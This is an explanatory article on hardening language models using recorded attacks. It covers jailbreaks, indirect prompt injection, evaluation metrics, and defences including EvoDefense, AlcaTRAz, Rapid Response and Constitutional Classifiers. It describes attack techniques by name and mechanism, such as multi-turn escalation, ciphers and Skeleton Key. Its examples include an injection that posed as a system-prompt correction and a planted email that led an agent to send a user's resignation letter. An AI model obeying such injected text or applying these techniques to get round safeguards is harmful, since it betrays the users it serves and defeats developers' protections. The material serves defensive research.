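# Hardening a deployed language model with the attacks that broke it

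## Turning successful attacks into defences: the basic loop and how it is tested

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do agents, which can also take actions for a user, such as opening web pages, sending email or moving money. Developers train the models to refuse harmful requests and keep to the user's task, but people keep finding inputs that get round this training. Developers try to find those inputs first by attacking their own models, which is called red-teaming.

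To harden a deployed model (the target model), developers keep a record of the attacks that worked against it, called the attack record, and use it to build a countermeasure, or robustness measure. In much of the recent work, the countermeasure is built by a second model, or a training process built around one, called the defence model. Security engineers call this pairing of attack and defence purple-teaming, because they call attackers the red team and defenders the blue team. It is fairly easy to check that a hardened model withstands the attacks in the record, but attackers can use different ones, so the model's performance against unrecorded attacks matters more.

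### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give a user help that its developer trained it to refuse. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe jailbreaking as rewriting a harmful request that the model would refuse into one that it answers. In early jailbreaks, users asked the model to play a character without rules. In later ones, attackers use a second language model to rewrite the request, or spread it over several turns of conversation. However the request is worded, the user is seeking something harmful, so the correct response is simply to refuse.

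In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in data that an agent will read, and these instructions divert the agent from the user's task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets a job's requirements, when the candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the model to approve it. This works because the model receives its instructions and the CV as one stream of tokens (word fragments), with no built-in separation between them. Engineers learned to prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands and data apart. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a similar fix.

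The recruiter's request is legitimate, and a model that refuses to read the CV blocks the candidate's attack but doesn't do what the recruiter asked. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies two yes/no checks to each run of an agent: whether it carried out the attacker's task, and whether it completed the user's. An agent that halts gets a "no" on both. The agent has to ignore the injected instruction and still use the harmless text around it, which it needs for the job.

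A demonstration in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) shows both failures at once. OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply. An agent that noticed the email and stopped would have avoided the resignation but still failed to write the reply.

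### From attack to record to countermeasure

The loop begins with attacks on the target, which may come from a person, a fixed list of prompts or another model trained for the purpose. Most attempts fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of about 3%. A developer who stored only the successes would keep a small and rather unrepresentative part of what people tried.

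Each attack then gets an effectiveness score, which records how far it got. The simplest score is yes or no, and for agents a program can often assign it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test environment with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. Each attacker's goal comes with a function that checks the state of the environment afterwards, for instance whether money has left the account. *AgentDojo* uses these programs rather than a judge model (a language model that does the scoring) because an injection that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

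Jailbreaks rarely allow such a check, because telling whether a response is harmful requires reading it. A judge model usually does this. In Xu and colleagues' definition, the judge compares the target's response with the original harmful request and does not look at the jailbreak prompt, which may have disguised the request beyond recognition.

A judge can also give a graded score. *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which 1 means full compliance with a harmful request, 10 means none, and a threshold separates unsafe responses from safe ones. Unlike a yes/no outcome, a graded score lets a developer see near misses and tell which of two failed countermeasures came closer to working. But the results depend on how the judge distinguishes a 4 from a 6, and on where the developer sets the threshold. Yes/no outcomes are coarser but easier to verify, and some systems,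 including He and colleagues', train on them directly.

The developer then stores the successful attacks. For each injection, He and colleagues keep the user's task, the attacker's task and the injected text. A jailbreak entry has the harmful request and the prompt that carried it. A fuller record adds the target's response and the score, which are useful later because a defence model can learn more from seeing how the target failed than from knowing only that it did. It also helps to record the attack technique, meaning how the attack works apart from its wording and goal, because otherwise a developer with a thousand entries cannot tell whether they represent many techniques or only one.

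From the record the defence model produces a robustness measure, the developer applies it, and testing starts again. Three numbers matter at this point. Debenedetti and colleagues define them for agents as follows:

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A case is one user task paired with one attacker's task.
- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present.
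- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task, without any harmful side effects.

Not every paper applies the last clause. For example, He and colleagues check only whether the agent completed the user's task, so an agent that does so and also leaks an address book would count towards their figure but not AgentDojo's. Definitions of ASR vary too. Xu and colleagues divide by the number of attempts, which can give a very different result from dividing by the number of cases. If one success is enough to lose a case, a case that holds nine times and breaks on the tenth gives 10% by attempts and 100% by cases.

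ASR means little without the other two numbers, because an agent that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Xu and colleagues note that a defence that always produces safe-looking but uninformative output can score as robust. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark, InjecAgent, for reporting ASR without a utility figure, because readers then can't tell how much a defence makes the agent less useful.

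If a judge model's scores shaped the countermeasure, a good result from the same judge in the retest may only mean that the defence has been fitted to that judge. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attackers and defenders against each other, therefore uses separate models to supply the training signal and to measure success, and takes its test attacks from outside the training loop.

### Prompts, filters and weights

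The quickest defence is to add a safety instruction to the prompt, since it takes effect with the next request. A developer can write the instruction into the system prompt, which precedes every conversation, or have a defence model write one for a particular request. The developer only needs to be able to change the target's input, so the method works even on a model rented from another company. However, the instruction is part of the same stream of tokens as the attack, and nothing forces the target to give it priority.

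A filter screens a model's inputs, outputs or both. It requires control of the traffic but no access to the model's internals. Updating it means adding a rule or retraining a classifier, which is usually much less work than retraining the model. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) says the company runs monitors alongside safety training because it can update them rapidly when it uncovers a new attack. At least in their simplest form, filters suit jailbreaks better than injections. Blocking a jailbreak prompt doesn't affect honest users, whereas blocking an email that contains an injection also withholds the rest of the email.

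A developer can change the model itself by giving it new weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. In adversarial training, the developer trains the target on recorded attacks paired with the desired behaviour, which is a refusal for a jailbreak and a finished user task for an injection. This requires full access to the model. Xu and colleagues find it among the most common kinds of defence because it adds almost no overhead when the model is in use, but they note that each model must be trained separately, which takes computing power, expertise and data. It is also the slowest defence to reach users, since the developer has to train a new version, check that it has not got worse at ordinary work and release it.

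Developers can use the same record of attacks to improve three kinds of defence. OpenAI uses the attacks it finds against Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, to train new versions of the agent and to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which documents an earlier browsing agent, offers a rough comparison of prompting with fuller measures. OpenAI assembled 31 injection scenarios to which older versions of the model had at some point been susceptible. The agent fell for 62% of them with no mitigations, 47% with prompting alone, and 23% in its final form. Prompting lowered the rate by 15 percentage points, and the final model lowered it by another 24. The agent resisted more than a third of the scenarios before OpenAI applied any mitigation, even though each had worked on some older version. Using the original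 100% success rate as the baseline would therefore have given the countermeasures too much credit.

### Four levels of novelty

The Operator scenarios were known attacks, and a good score on known attacks is the least one should expect from hardening. Claims about "new" or "unseen" attacks are harder to assess, because authors use these words for quite different things. Four levels cover most of the uses:

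1. A rewording of a recorded attack. The technique and the task stay the same and only the text changes.
2. A recorded technique on a new task. The attacker uses a known trick to get something that the record does not mention.
3. A technique or attack method absent from the record.
4. An adaptive attacker, who works against the hardened model itself and revises the attack over repeated attempts.

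Some defences fail even at level 1. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, since there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. A defence that has learned something about the attack technique should do better. But if a developer splits a record of attacks at random into training and test sets, many test attacks will be rewordings of training attacks, and the test will measure little beyond level 1.

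Level 2 requires holding back tasks, while level 3 requires holding back techniques from every stage at which the defence could have learned from them. *DARWIN* (2026), which evolves a jailbreak attacker and a filter together, reserves whole families of attack for evaluation and excludes them from both the attacker's development and the filter's training. It does not adapt the test prompts to the filter's responses, so the test is level 3 rather than level 4.

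Static attacks are fixed in advance and do not change in response to the model under test. Even attacks found by a sophisticated search are static if the search ran against the model before hardening. Replaying them on the hardened model shows whether old attacks still work, but finding out whether new ones exist requires a new search against that model. Static tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, meaning that they score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate good defences from better ones.

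The case for level 4 comes largely from retests of defences that had looked strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to beat 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

How well a defence holds up depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *Indirect Prompt Injections* ran attacks in three stages against AgentDojo's messaging tasks. Against a defence called PromptArmor, the first stage succeeded 8% of the time, and the cumulative success rate reached 75.5% by the end of the third. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) kept attacking over hundreds of rounds and graded the severity of what the target leaked. Five defences broke, at rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277, while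 output filtering and a multi-layer defence never did. All of them would have passed a 30-round test. The severity grades gave little warning, staying near zero throughout the probing and then jumping to 0.9 or higher in a single round. A level 4 result should therefore be reported with the attack budget used to obtain it.

Levels 1 to 3 describe how far an attack is from the record, whereas level 4 describes how the attacker works, so the levels are not strictly ordered. An adaptive attacker may well succeed with a mere rewording. He and colleagues try to clear up some confusion over the word "adaptive". Machine-learning researchers tend to use it for an attacker who knows how the defence works, and security researchers for one who refines an attack by repeated interaction. Level 4 requires repeated interaction, and the test is harder still if the attacker also knows how the defence works.

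Whether an attack or defence works on a different model is a separate question, since an attack that is old in every respect may still be untried on a particular model. Xu and colleagues measure this for attacks with a transfer ratio, the success rate on the second model divided by the rate on the first. In the public competition, attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. A record of attacks on a weak model may therefore be a poor guide to what threatens a strong one. A developer can easily move a defensive prompt or filter to another model, but a defence trained into a model's weights stays with that model.

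### An invented example

Suppose a developer has logged five jailbreak attempts against a chatbot. The attempts, techniques and scores below are made up. A judge model scored each response from 1 (the chatbot complied fully) to 10 (it gave no harmful help), and the developer counts any score below 5 as a successful attack.

| Attempt | Technique | Harmful request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fictional framing | Phishing email | 2 |
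| B | Fictional framing, in other words | Phishing email | 3 |
| C | Fictional framing | Forged prescription | 4 |
| D | False claim of professional authority | Phishing email | 6 |
| E | Request split over several turns | Forged prescription | 1 |

Four of the five attempts succeeded, so the ASR by attempt is 80%. The ASR by harmful request is 100%, because both requests got through at least once. With a threshold of 4, attempt C would no longer count as a success, and the ASR by attempt would fall to 60% even though the chatbot had not changed.

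For a prompt measure, the developer or the defence model would read A, B, C and E and look for what they have in common. This might lead to two instructions, that a story does not make harmful content harmless and that the chatbot should judge a conversation as a whole. The developer could start using them the same afternoon.

A filter would use the same four attempts as examples of what to block. It could also use D, which mostly failed, because a filter learns to recognise attacks whether or not they succeed. It would also need similar-looking harmless examples, such as real short stories and real questions about prescriptions, or it might learn to block fiction. A filter that reads one message at a time may find nothing wrong with any of the messages in attempt E.

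To change the model's weights, the developer would pair each of the four successful attacks with a refusal and train the chatbot on the pairs, again with harmless requests mixed in. If the attacks had been injections, the developer would pair each one with a completed user task instead. The model would learn the same lesson about fiction from three of the four pairs. Only one pair would cover the split request, although it was the most damaging attack in the log.

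To test the result at level 1, the developer would reword attempt A. At level 2, the developer would keep the fictional framing but ask for something else, such as malicious software. At level 3, the developer could hide a harmful request in a cipher, since nothing in the log resembles that. At level 4, an attacker gets the hardened chatbot and some number of tries. After finding that stories no longer work, the attacker might try the claim of authority used in attempt D. That attempt scored 6 the first time, which was on the safe side of the threshold, so neither the prompt nor the training took it into account.

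## EvoDefense: a guard model that writes defensive prompts from scored failures

The developer in the invented example read a few logged attacks and wrote two general instructions for the system prompt. EvoDefense, which Li and colleagues published in May 2026, instead uses a second language model as the defence model. This model, called the guard, writes new instructions for each suspicious request and learns from a record of its own failed and successful prompts. Like other prompt-based defences, EvoDefense needs no access to the target's weights.

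### How the system handles a request

A small classifier first labels each request safe or unsafe. Safe requests go straight to the target, and unsafe ones go to the guard, a copy of the small open model Qwen-3-4B.

The guard writes a defensive prompt instead of answering the request. The prompt has three parts. The task summary describes what the user is trying to achieve, the risky elements are whatever is harmful or manipulative in the request, and the response guidelines set out what the target should refuse, what it can still answer and how. If a user asked for a phishing email inside a short story, the guard might list the deception as the risk and tell the target to decline the email but help with the plot.

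The target receives this prompt in place of the user's request. The guard's instructions forbid it to copy out the full request, so the target sees a plain description of what the user wants. This removes most of the exact wording that many jailbreaks depend on, such as an elaborate role-play or a string of odd characters.

A scorer, the language model DeepSeek-V3.1, then compares the target's answer with the original request and rates its safety from 1 to 10 in half-point steps. The pass mark is 8.5, so an answer that scores 8 fails, even though 8 counts as a strong defence under the scorer's instructions.

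After a failure, the guard writes a new prompt. Its input now includes its most recent failed attempts and an instruction to learn from them and try a different approach. The guard also adds a short note on what it has changed. The loop continues until an answer passes or the system reaches a round limit, which was 15 during training.

### From stored failures to training pairs

Each round leaves an entry in a library: the request, the defensive prompt, the target's answer, the score and the guard's note. Many of the stored prompts are bad, so Li and colleagues do not train on all of them. They pick out pairs of prompts written for the same request, one that worked and one that did not. A pair has to meet three conditions:

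- The preferred prompt scored above a lower threshold.
- The rejected prompt scored below an upper threshold.
- The gap between the scores is larger than a margin.

Both thresholds are 8.5 and the margin is 1.0. Because scores move in half-point steps, the preferred prompt must score at least 9 and the rejected one at most 8. A 9 paired with an 8 still fails because the gap must be larger than 1.

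Suppose the guard writes three prompts for one request and they score 4, 7 and 9. The third prompt can be paired with either of the others, but the first two cannot be paired with each other, despite the gap of 3, because 7 is too low a score for a preferred prompt. Within one pass through the data, requests that the guard handles at the first attempt produce no pairs, and neither do requests where every attempt fails, so the training data comes from requests that the guard handles only after at least one failure.

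The guard then learns from the pairs through a method called ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, developed it to fix a problem with training on good examples alone. When they trained a small model only on preferred responses, the rejected responses became more likely too, since the two kinds have a lot in common. ORPO therefore adds a penalty that pushes them apart. For a request $x$, a preferred prompt $y^+$ and a rejected prompt $y^-$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

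$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y^+|x)}{\text{odds}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the guard becomes more likely to write the preferred prompt. The second falls as the odds of the preferred prompt rise relative to those of the rejected one. The odds of a prompt are $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is an average probability per token, so a long prompt does not count as improbable merely for being long. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

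For the pair that scored 9 and 4, suppose the guard starts with $P = 0.5$ for the preferred prompt and $P = 0.6$ for the rejected one, so it favours the worse prompt. The odds are 1 and 1.5, and their ratio is 0.67. The first term is then 0.69 and the second 0.92. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a value Hong and colleagues used for one of their models, the loss is 0.78. If training moves the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio rises to 2.25, the terms fall to 0.51 and 0.37, and the loss falls to 0.55. The gradient from the second term also shrinks as the ratio grows, so training has the most effect on pairs where the guard favours the rejected prompt.

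The graded scores help choose the pairs but do not appear in the loss. The guard therefore learns which prompt in a pair was better but not by how much, and a qualifying pair scored 9 and 4 counts the same as one scored 9 and 7.

Li and colleagues train the guard whenever 20 pairs have accumulated, then continue the loop with the updated guard. They freeze it after two passes through the harmful training requests. Once in use, the system does not consult the stored library, so anything the guard retains from earlier attacks has to be in its weights. It can still see its failed attempts at the current request. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) instead uses a memory of rules drawn from past failures, which its system looks up while in use.

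### Results on fixed attacks

HarmBench, the main benchmark in these tests, is a set of 400 harmful requests. Li and colleagues took 80 of them for training and used two methods to turn each one into an attack prompt. GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to a request, and AutoDAN-Turbo uses a language model to discover jailbreak strategies on its own. They ran both methods only against Qwen-7B, an older open model. They then added 160 ordinary requests to the resulting 160 attack prompts.

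The tests used the other 320 HarmBench requests, seven target models and five attack methods. Three of the methods were not in the training data: AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR and TAP, in which an attacker model keeps revising a prompt based on the target's replies. For each target, the researchers generated the attacks without a defence and replayed them with EvoDefense on, so the attacks were static. The guard had one round per request.

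The table gives ASR in per cent, without and then with EvoDefense. There are no AutoDAN or GCG figures for the three closed models.

| Target | AutoDAN (unseen) | PAIR (unseen) | TAP (unseen) | GCG (trained on) | AutoDAN-Turbo (trained on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 50.9 → 0.6 | 41.9 → 8.1 | 44.7 → 6.9 | 59.1 → 2.5 | 39.7 → 4.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0 → 0.9 | 26.6 → 5.9 | 14.1 → 2.5 | 43.1 → 0.0 | 43.4 → 6.2 |
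| Vicuna-7B | 67.2 → 0.9 | 53.8 → 9.1 | 50.9 → 9.1 | 66.9 → 1.6 | 40.0 → 4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.5 → 0.6 | 52.2 → 8.8 | 58.8 → 0.6 | 69.1 → 0.6 | 45.9 → 8.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 2.2 → 1.6 | 0.6 → 0.6 | – | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | – | 13.1 → 2.2 | 15.6 → 3.8 | – | 10.0 → 0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 30.6 → 6.3 | 29.1 → 10.3 | – | 29.4 → 8.4 |

The last two columns are level 2 tests, since the attack methods are familiar but the requests are new. The first three are nominally level 3, and the reductions there are large. The defence also works on six models not used in its training, as one would hope, since it acts on the request rather than the target model.

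There is some reason to discount the results on unseen attacks, though. AutoDAN-Turbo invents its own strategies instead of using a fixed list, so the guard may well have been exposed to the techniques that PAIR and TAP use, even though those two methods are new to it.

AutoDAN is also an easy test. The classifier flagged every AutoDAN prompt on all four open models, but so did Qwen3-Guard, a separate safety filter that Li and colleagues did not train on their record. The AutoDAN results are therefore weak evidence of what EvoDefense learned from the record.

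The AutoDAN figures for Llama-3-8B look wrong. All six rival defences appear to raise the ASR from 5.0% to between 17.2% and 46.3%. One of them, Self Defense, only checks whether the target's answer describes something harmful, which should not create successful attacks. The undefended figure probably comes from a different set-up or is too low for some other reason.

The defence could add very little on Claude Haiku 4.5 because few attacks succeeded without it. Of 320 requests, PAIR succeeded on about 7 without the defence and 5 with it, TAP on 2 in both cases, and AutoDAN-Turbo on 13 without it and 7 with it. A developer whose model is this resistant would be adding a classifier and a guard to stop a handful of attacks. Gemini 3 Flash, where attacks succeeded around 30% of the time before the defence was added, provides much better evidence that the system can help a recent commercial model.

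### The cost to ordinary requests

Li and colleagues measured usefulness on 200 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval. A judge model compared each target model's answer with one from text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the target's answer. On Qwen-7B it fell from 79.8% to 78.0%. Across the seven targets, the loss ranged from 0.8 percentage points on Vicuna-7B and Gemini 3 Flash to 3.2 on Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the least to gain.

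The small size of these losses is the best argument for EvoDefense over other defenses. Semantic Smooth has a language model rewrite the request but does not learn from an attack record. It did as well as EvoDefense against the unseen PAIR and TAP attacks on Qwen-7B, with ASRs of 7.5% and 6.9%, but it cut the win rate to 46.0%.

The test is fairly easy for the classifier, which learned what a safe request looks like from other AlpacaEval prompts. Most of these requests are also plainly harmless. The classifier would be much more likely to flag a novelist writing about a poisoning or a nurse asking about overdoses, and AlpacaEval provides little evidence of how often that would happen.

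### More rounds and an adaptive attacker

A second round helped a good deal. On Qwen-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 8.1% to 2.8%, and on Vicuna-7B, TAP's fell from 9.1% to 0.9%. Further rounds made little difference. Some results got worse with more rounds, such as TAP's success rate on Mistral-7B, which rose from 0.6% with one round to 3.4% with two. Extra rounds only replace answers that the scorer has already failed, so they should not add successful attacks. The rise may be chance variation between runs, or the scorer's judgments may differ from those behind the final ASR, whose source Li and colleagues do not specify. Either way, differences of two or three percentage points in the table above don't mean much.

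Each extra round also costs another call to the guard, the target and the scorer while the user waits.

In the adaptive test, AutoDAN-Turbo attacked the defended system directly and had up to 20 iterations to revise its approach. It succeeded on 6.3% of requests with Qwen-7B as the target, 7.5% with Llama-3-8B, 5.6% with Vicuna-7B and 11.3% with Mistral-7B. Without a defence, its success rates ranged from 30.5% to 45.3%. The defence also raised the average number of iterations the attacker needed to about 15 to 17, compared with 6 to 9 without it.

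This is a level 4 test, but a weak one. AutoDAN-Turbo is one of the two methods in the training data, and it was not designed to exploit EvoDefense specifically. Against Qwen-7B with no defence, it succeeded less often in this test (30.5%) than in the fixed-attack test (39.7%), which suggests that the attack was not run at full strength. Twenty iterations is also few, since some defences break only after dozens or hundreds of rounds.

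An attacker who knew the design would probably attack the classifier, because a request it labels safe reaches the target unchanged. The classifier missed between 9% and 19% of PAIR and TAP prompts, depending on the target, even though those prompts were not written to evade it.

### What the trained guard adds

EvoDefense combines a classifier, a rewriting step and a guard trained on scored failures. Only the rewriting step and the guard distinguish it from an ordinary filter. It would be useful to know how much each part contributes to the result.

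If a developer removed the guard and refused every flagged request, no flagged request could succeed, so the ASR would be at least as low as it is with the guard. In the one-round tests, it might have been much lower. PAIR's success rate on Qwen-7B was 8.1% with one round and 2.2% with five. Extra rounds cannot help with requests that the classifier missed, because those skip the loop, so misses seem to account for only about 2 of the 8.1 percentage points. The other 6 or so came from requests that the classifier flagged but the guard's first prompt failed to make safe. Refusing all flagged requests would have stopped these.

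The case for the guard therefore depends on more useful answers, and the evidence for those is thin. On harmful requests from AdvBench, a second benchmark, EvoDefense averaged 2.1 for helpfulness and Qwen3-Guard averaged 1.0, on a scale from 1 to 4 where 1 is a flat refusal and 2 is safety advice without direct help. So EvoDefense typically just added some advice to a refusal. The guard should help honest users more when the classifier flags them by mistake, because it can still tell the target to answer them. Li and colleagues do not measure that group separately.

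It is also unclear whether the training improved the guard. Running the same system with an untrained copy of Qwen-3-4B and the same written instructions would settle this. Ablation studies usually remove components one at a time, but the paper's only varies the number of rounds, and the appendix doesn't test an untrained guard either. The untrained guard can't have been useless, because training did not start until the system had collected 20 pairs, each of which needed a prompt that scored above 8.5.

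The closest thing to evidence about the record is a test in which Li and colleagues added TAP attacks to the training data. On Gemini 3 Flash, TAP's success rate fell from 10.3% to 3.1%. PAIR's also fell, from 6.3% to 3.1%, although the training data still contained no PAIR attacks. This looks like a benefit of a wider record, at least for methods as closely related as TAP and PAIR.

However, the whole improvement might come from a better classifier rather than from the guard. The researchers retrained the classifier on TAP as well, and the share of PAIR prompts it missed on Gemini fell from 11.3% to 0.9%.

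### A rule chosen by search

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) also starts from scored attacks, but its defence is much simpler. A single fixed rule inserts punctuation marks at certain points in every prompt before it reaches the target model. The words stay legible, so ordinary questions still make sense, but the punctuation disrupts the precise structure that many jailbreaks depend on.

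A program finds the rule through genetic programming, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with 50 random rules, tries each one on a set of attack prompts and has a judge model score the target's answers from 0 to 10. Here 10 means full compliance, the reverse of EvoDefense's scale. The program then combines and mutates the better rules and repeats the process for 105 generations. It selects the rule with the lowest total score, after a small penalty for making prompts longer. Unlike in ORPO, the size of each score counts, so lowering an answer's score from 9 to 5 improves the rule's total.

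The attack record for this search held only 230 prompts, made from ten cybersecurity requests, each in its plain form and in 22 jailbroken versions. Reš and colleagues then tested the rule on 1,120 other requests and 33 open models. The mean score for harmful requests fell from 6.65 to 4.48, and the share of seriously harmful answers, those scoring 8 or more, fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. On short everyday questions, where a high score is good, the mean fell from 8.62 to 8.35. This is a level 2 result because all 22 attack methods appeared in both training and testing.

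Reš and colleagues acknowledge that the same judge selected the rule and graded the final test, so the rule may partly suit that judge's scoring. They also acknowledge that they did not compare the rule with the same amount of random punctuation, so the value of learning is as uncertain here as it is for EvoDefense. In one of their comparisons, RA-LLM, which randomly deletes parts of the prompt, lowered the mean score to 5.52, about half the learned rule's improvement. But it did not reduce the share of answers scoring 8 or more, so the search may have found something that random damage does not provide.

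The test used only attacks that were fixed in advance. Reš and colleagues claim no robustness against an attacker who knows the rule, since that attacker could apply it to each attempt and keep searching until something worked. Their results also suggest that the defence is weak against search. The attack that held up best optimises its wording by random search, and its median score was still 8 with the defence in place.

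### When the attacker knows the prompt

In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (June 2026), Huang and Deng tested how well a defensive prompt works against an attacker who knows what it contains. In their setup, a logic solver, a program whose answers can be checked independently, produces a verdict, and a language model reports it to the user. The attacker uses indirect prompt injection, planting text in or beside the logical formula to make the model report the opposite conclusion.

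Across five open models and four fixed injections, the attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.61. The rate fell to 0.14 when the researchers gave the models a hardened system prompt, which told them that the formula and any notes were untrusted and that nothing could override the verdict.

They also wrote two injections specifically to counter this prompt. One claimed that the warning about untrusted text did not apply to it, and its success rate fell from 0.64 against unhardened models to 0.43 against the hardened prompt. The other posed as a correction to the system prompt, and its rate fell from 0.75 to 0.22. Against unhardened models, both had succeeded more often than the average fixed injection. The hardened prompt cut the first injection's success rate by only a third, compared with more than three-quarters for the fixed attacks.

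Huang and Deng used a single fixed prompt, which they print in full, rather than one learned from an attack record. Their experiment therefore shows a weakness of defensive prompts in general but does not directly test learned ones. The attacker was informed but did not revise the injections after seeing them fail.

EvoDefense may be harder to attack in this way, because the guard writes a different prompt for each request and the user never sees it. But in the closest test of a learned prompt under determined attack, two search methods used by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% and 98% of the time against RPO, a defensive prompt optimised on earlier jailbreaks.

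## Rapid Response: retraining a filter on a few recorded jailbreaks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observed that new defences rarely last. Attackers publicly broke representation rerouting, a leading defence that alters a model's internal workings, within hours of its release. Peng and colleagues proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a few examples, instead of looking for a filter that withstands everything. Their filters block a suspicious request rather than rewriting it as EvoDefense does.

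The idea dates from November 2024. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since adopted it for its own products.

### One attack, a thousand variants

A filter trained on a single jailbreak will probably learn to recognise that prompt and not much else. Peng and colleagues therefore had a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, summarise the technique in one successful attack and then write a new prompt applying it to a different harmful request. They called this jailbreak proliferation and ran it 1,000 times for each technique.

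Their benchmark covers six techniques. One is PAIR, which the EvoDefense tests also used. The others are:

- many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying
- Crescendo, which escalates over several turns
- Cipher, which encodes the request
- ReNeLLM, which nests the request inside a task such as completing a piece of code
- Skeleton Key, which asks the model to attach a warning instead of refusing

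The targets were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind Llama Guard 2, a language model used as a filter. Peng and colleagues built five defences from the same attacks and variants.

| Defence | How it uses the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | Trains Llama Guard 2 on them, with an equal number of harmless requests | Lowest ASR on both familiar attacks and unseen variants |
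| Filter with examples | Adds the five most similar attacks to the filter's prompt | Lost less ground on unseen variants than the next two |
| Embedding classifier | Converts prompts to lists of numbers and trains a simple classifier on them | Much weaker on unseen variants |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on unseen variants |
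| Defensive prompt | A language model writes a suffix for the user's prompt that neutralises similar attacks | Sometimes better on unseen variants than on familiar attacks |

Retraining the filter using one example of each technique cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on unseen variants. These reductions are relative, so if half the attacks in each group had succeeded before retraining, 0.2% of familiar attacks and 3.2% of unseen variants would succeed afterwards.

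Most of this depended on the variants. Averaged over both kinds of test, the retrained filter's ASR was 12% with no variants and about 1.3% with 1,000 per technique. When there were fewer variants, Peng and colleagues repeated the data until the training set was the same size, so the improvement came from variety, not extra training. The defensive prompt beat the retrained filter when there were no variants but gained very little from adding them.

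The number of variants mattered more than their quality. The models used to generate them ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest lowered the retrained filter's attack success rate (ASR) by about 40%, though ASR did not fall steadily as the models got stronger. The other defences hardly benefited from stronger models.

Many of the variants were also faulty. One was supposed to ask how to build a bomb but asked how to build an emergency warning signal. The final training sets held about 1,000 attacks per technique, which suggests that the researchers left the faulty ones in. A filter that learns to treat such prompts as attacks could start blocking harmless requests, so checking the variants might help more than using a larger model to write them.

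To measure false alarms, Peng and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They set the retrained filter's threshold so that it would refuse about as often as the original did. Refusals rose with all five defences by a margin they consider acceptable, and only minimally with the retrained filter. However, they had also used WildChat requests as harmless examples when retraining the filter, and the original had probably not been trained on that dataset. The retrained filter might raise more false alarms on a different kind of traffic.

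### How new the unseen variants were

The test on familiar attacks is level 2, since only the harmful requests are new. The test on unseen variants falls between levels 2 and 3. For example, a filter trained on requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII code is tested on requests in Morse code. The encoding is new, but the technique of hiding a request in an encoding is the same.

Some variants were less novel than that. The unseen version of PAIR adds translated words, random characters and misspellings, all of which ReNeLLM attacks already use, and the filter had trained on ReNeLLM. Unlike DARWIN, Rapid Response did not hold back a whole technique, so its results provide little evidence about level 3.

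Peng and colleagues didn't run a level 4 test either. They chose the attacks before retraining the filter, and they acknowledge that someone who knew how the defence worked might design attacks around it. Such an attacker could target the filter. Ordinary many-shot jailbreaking never got past Llama Guard 2, so the researchers had to add text aimed at the filter to make the attack work.

### Constitutional Classifiers

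*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trains from written rules as well as known attacks. The rules, called a constitution, list permitted content, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers of both kinds. Other steps translate them, paraphrase them or rewrite them as jailbreaks. The rewriting uses known techniques from the attack record, and a model also uses these techniques to invent further attacks. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can add a rule or a technique and generate fresh training data.

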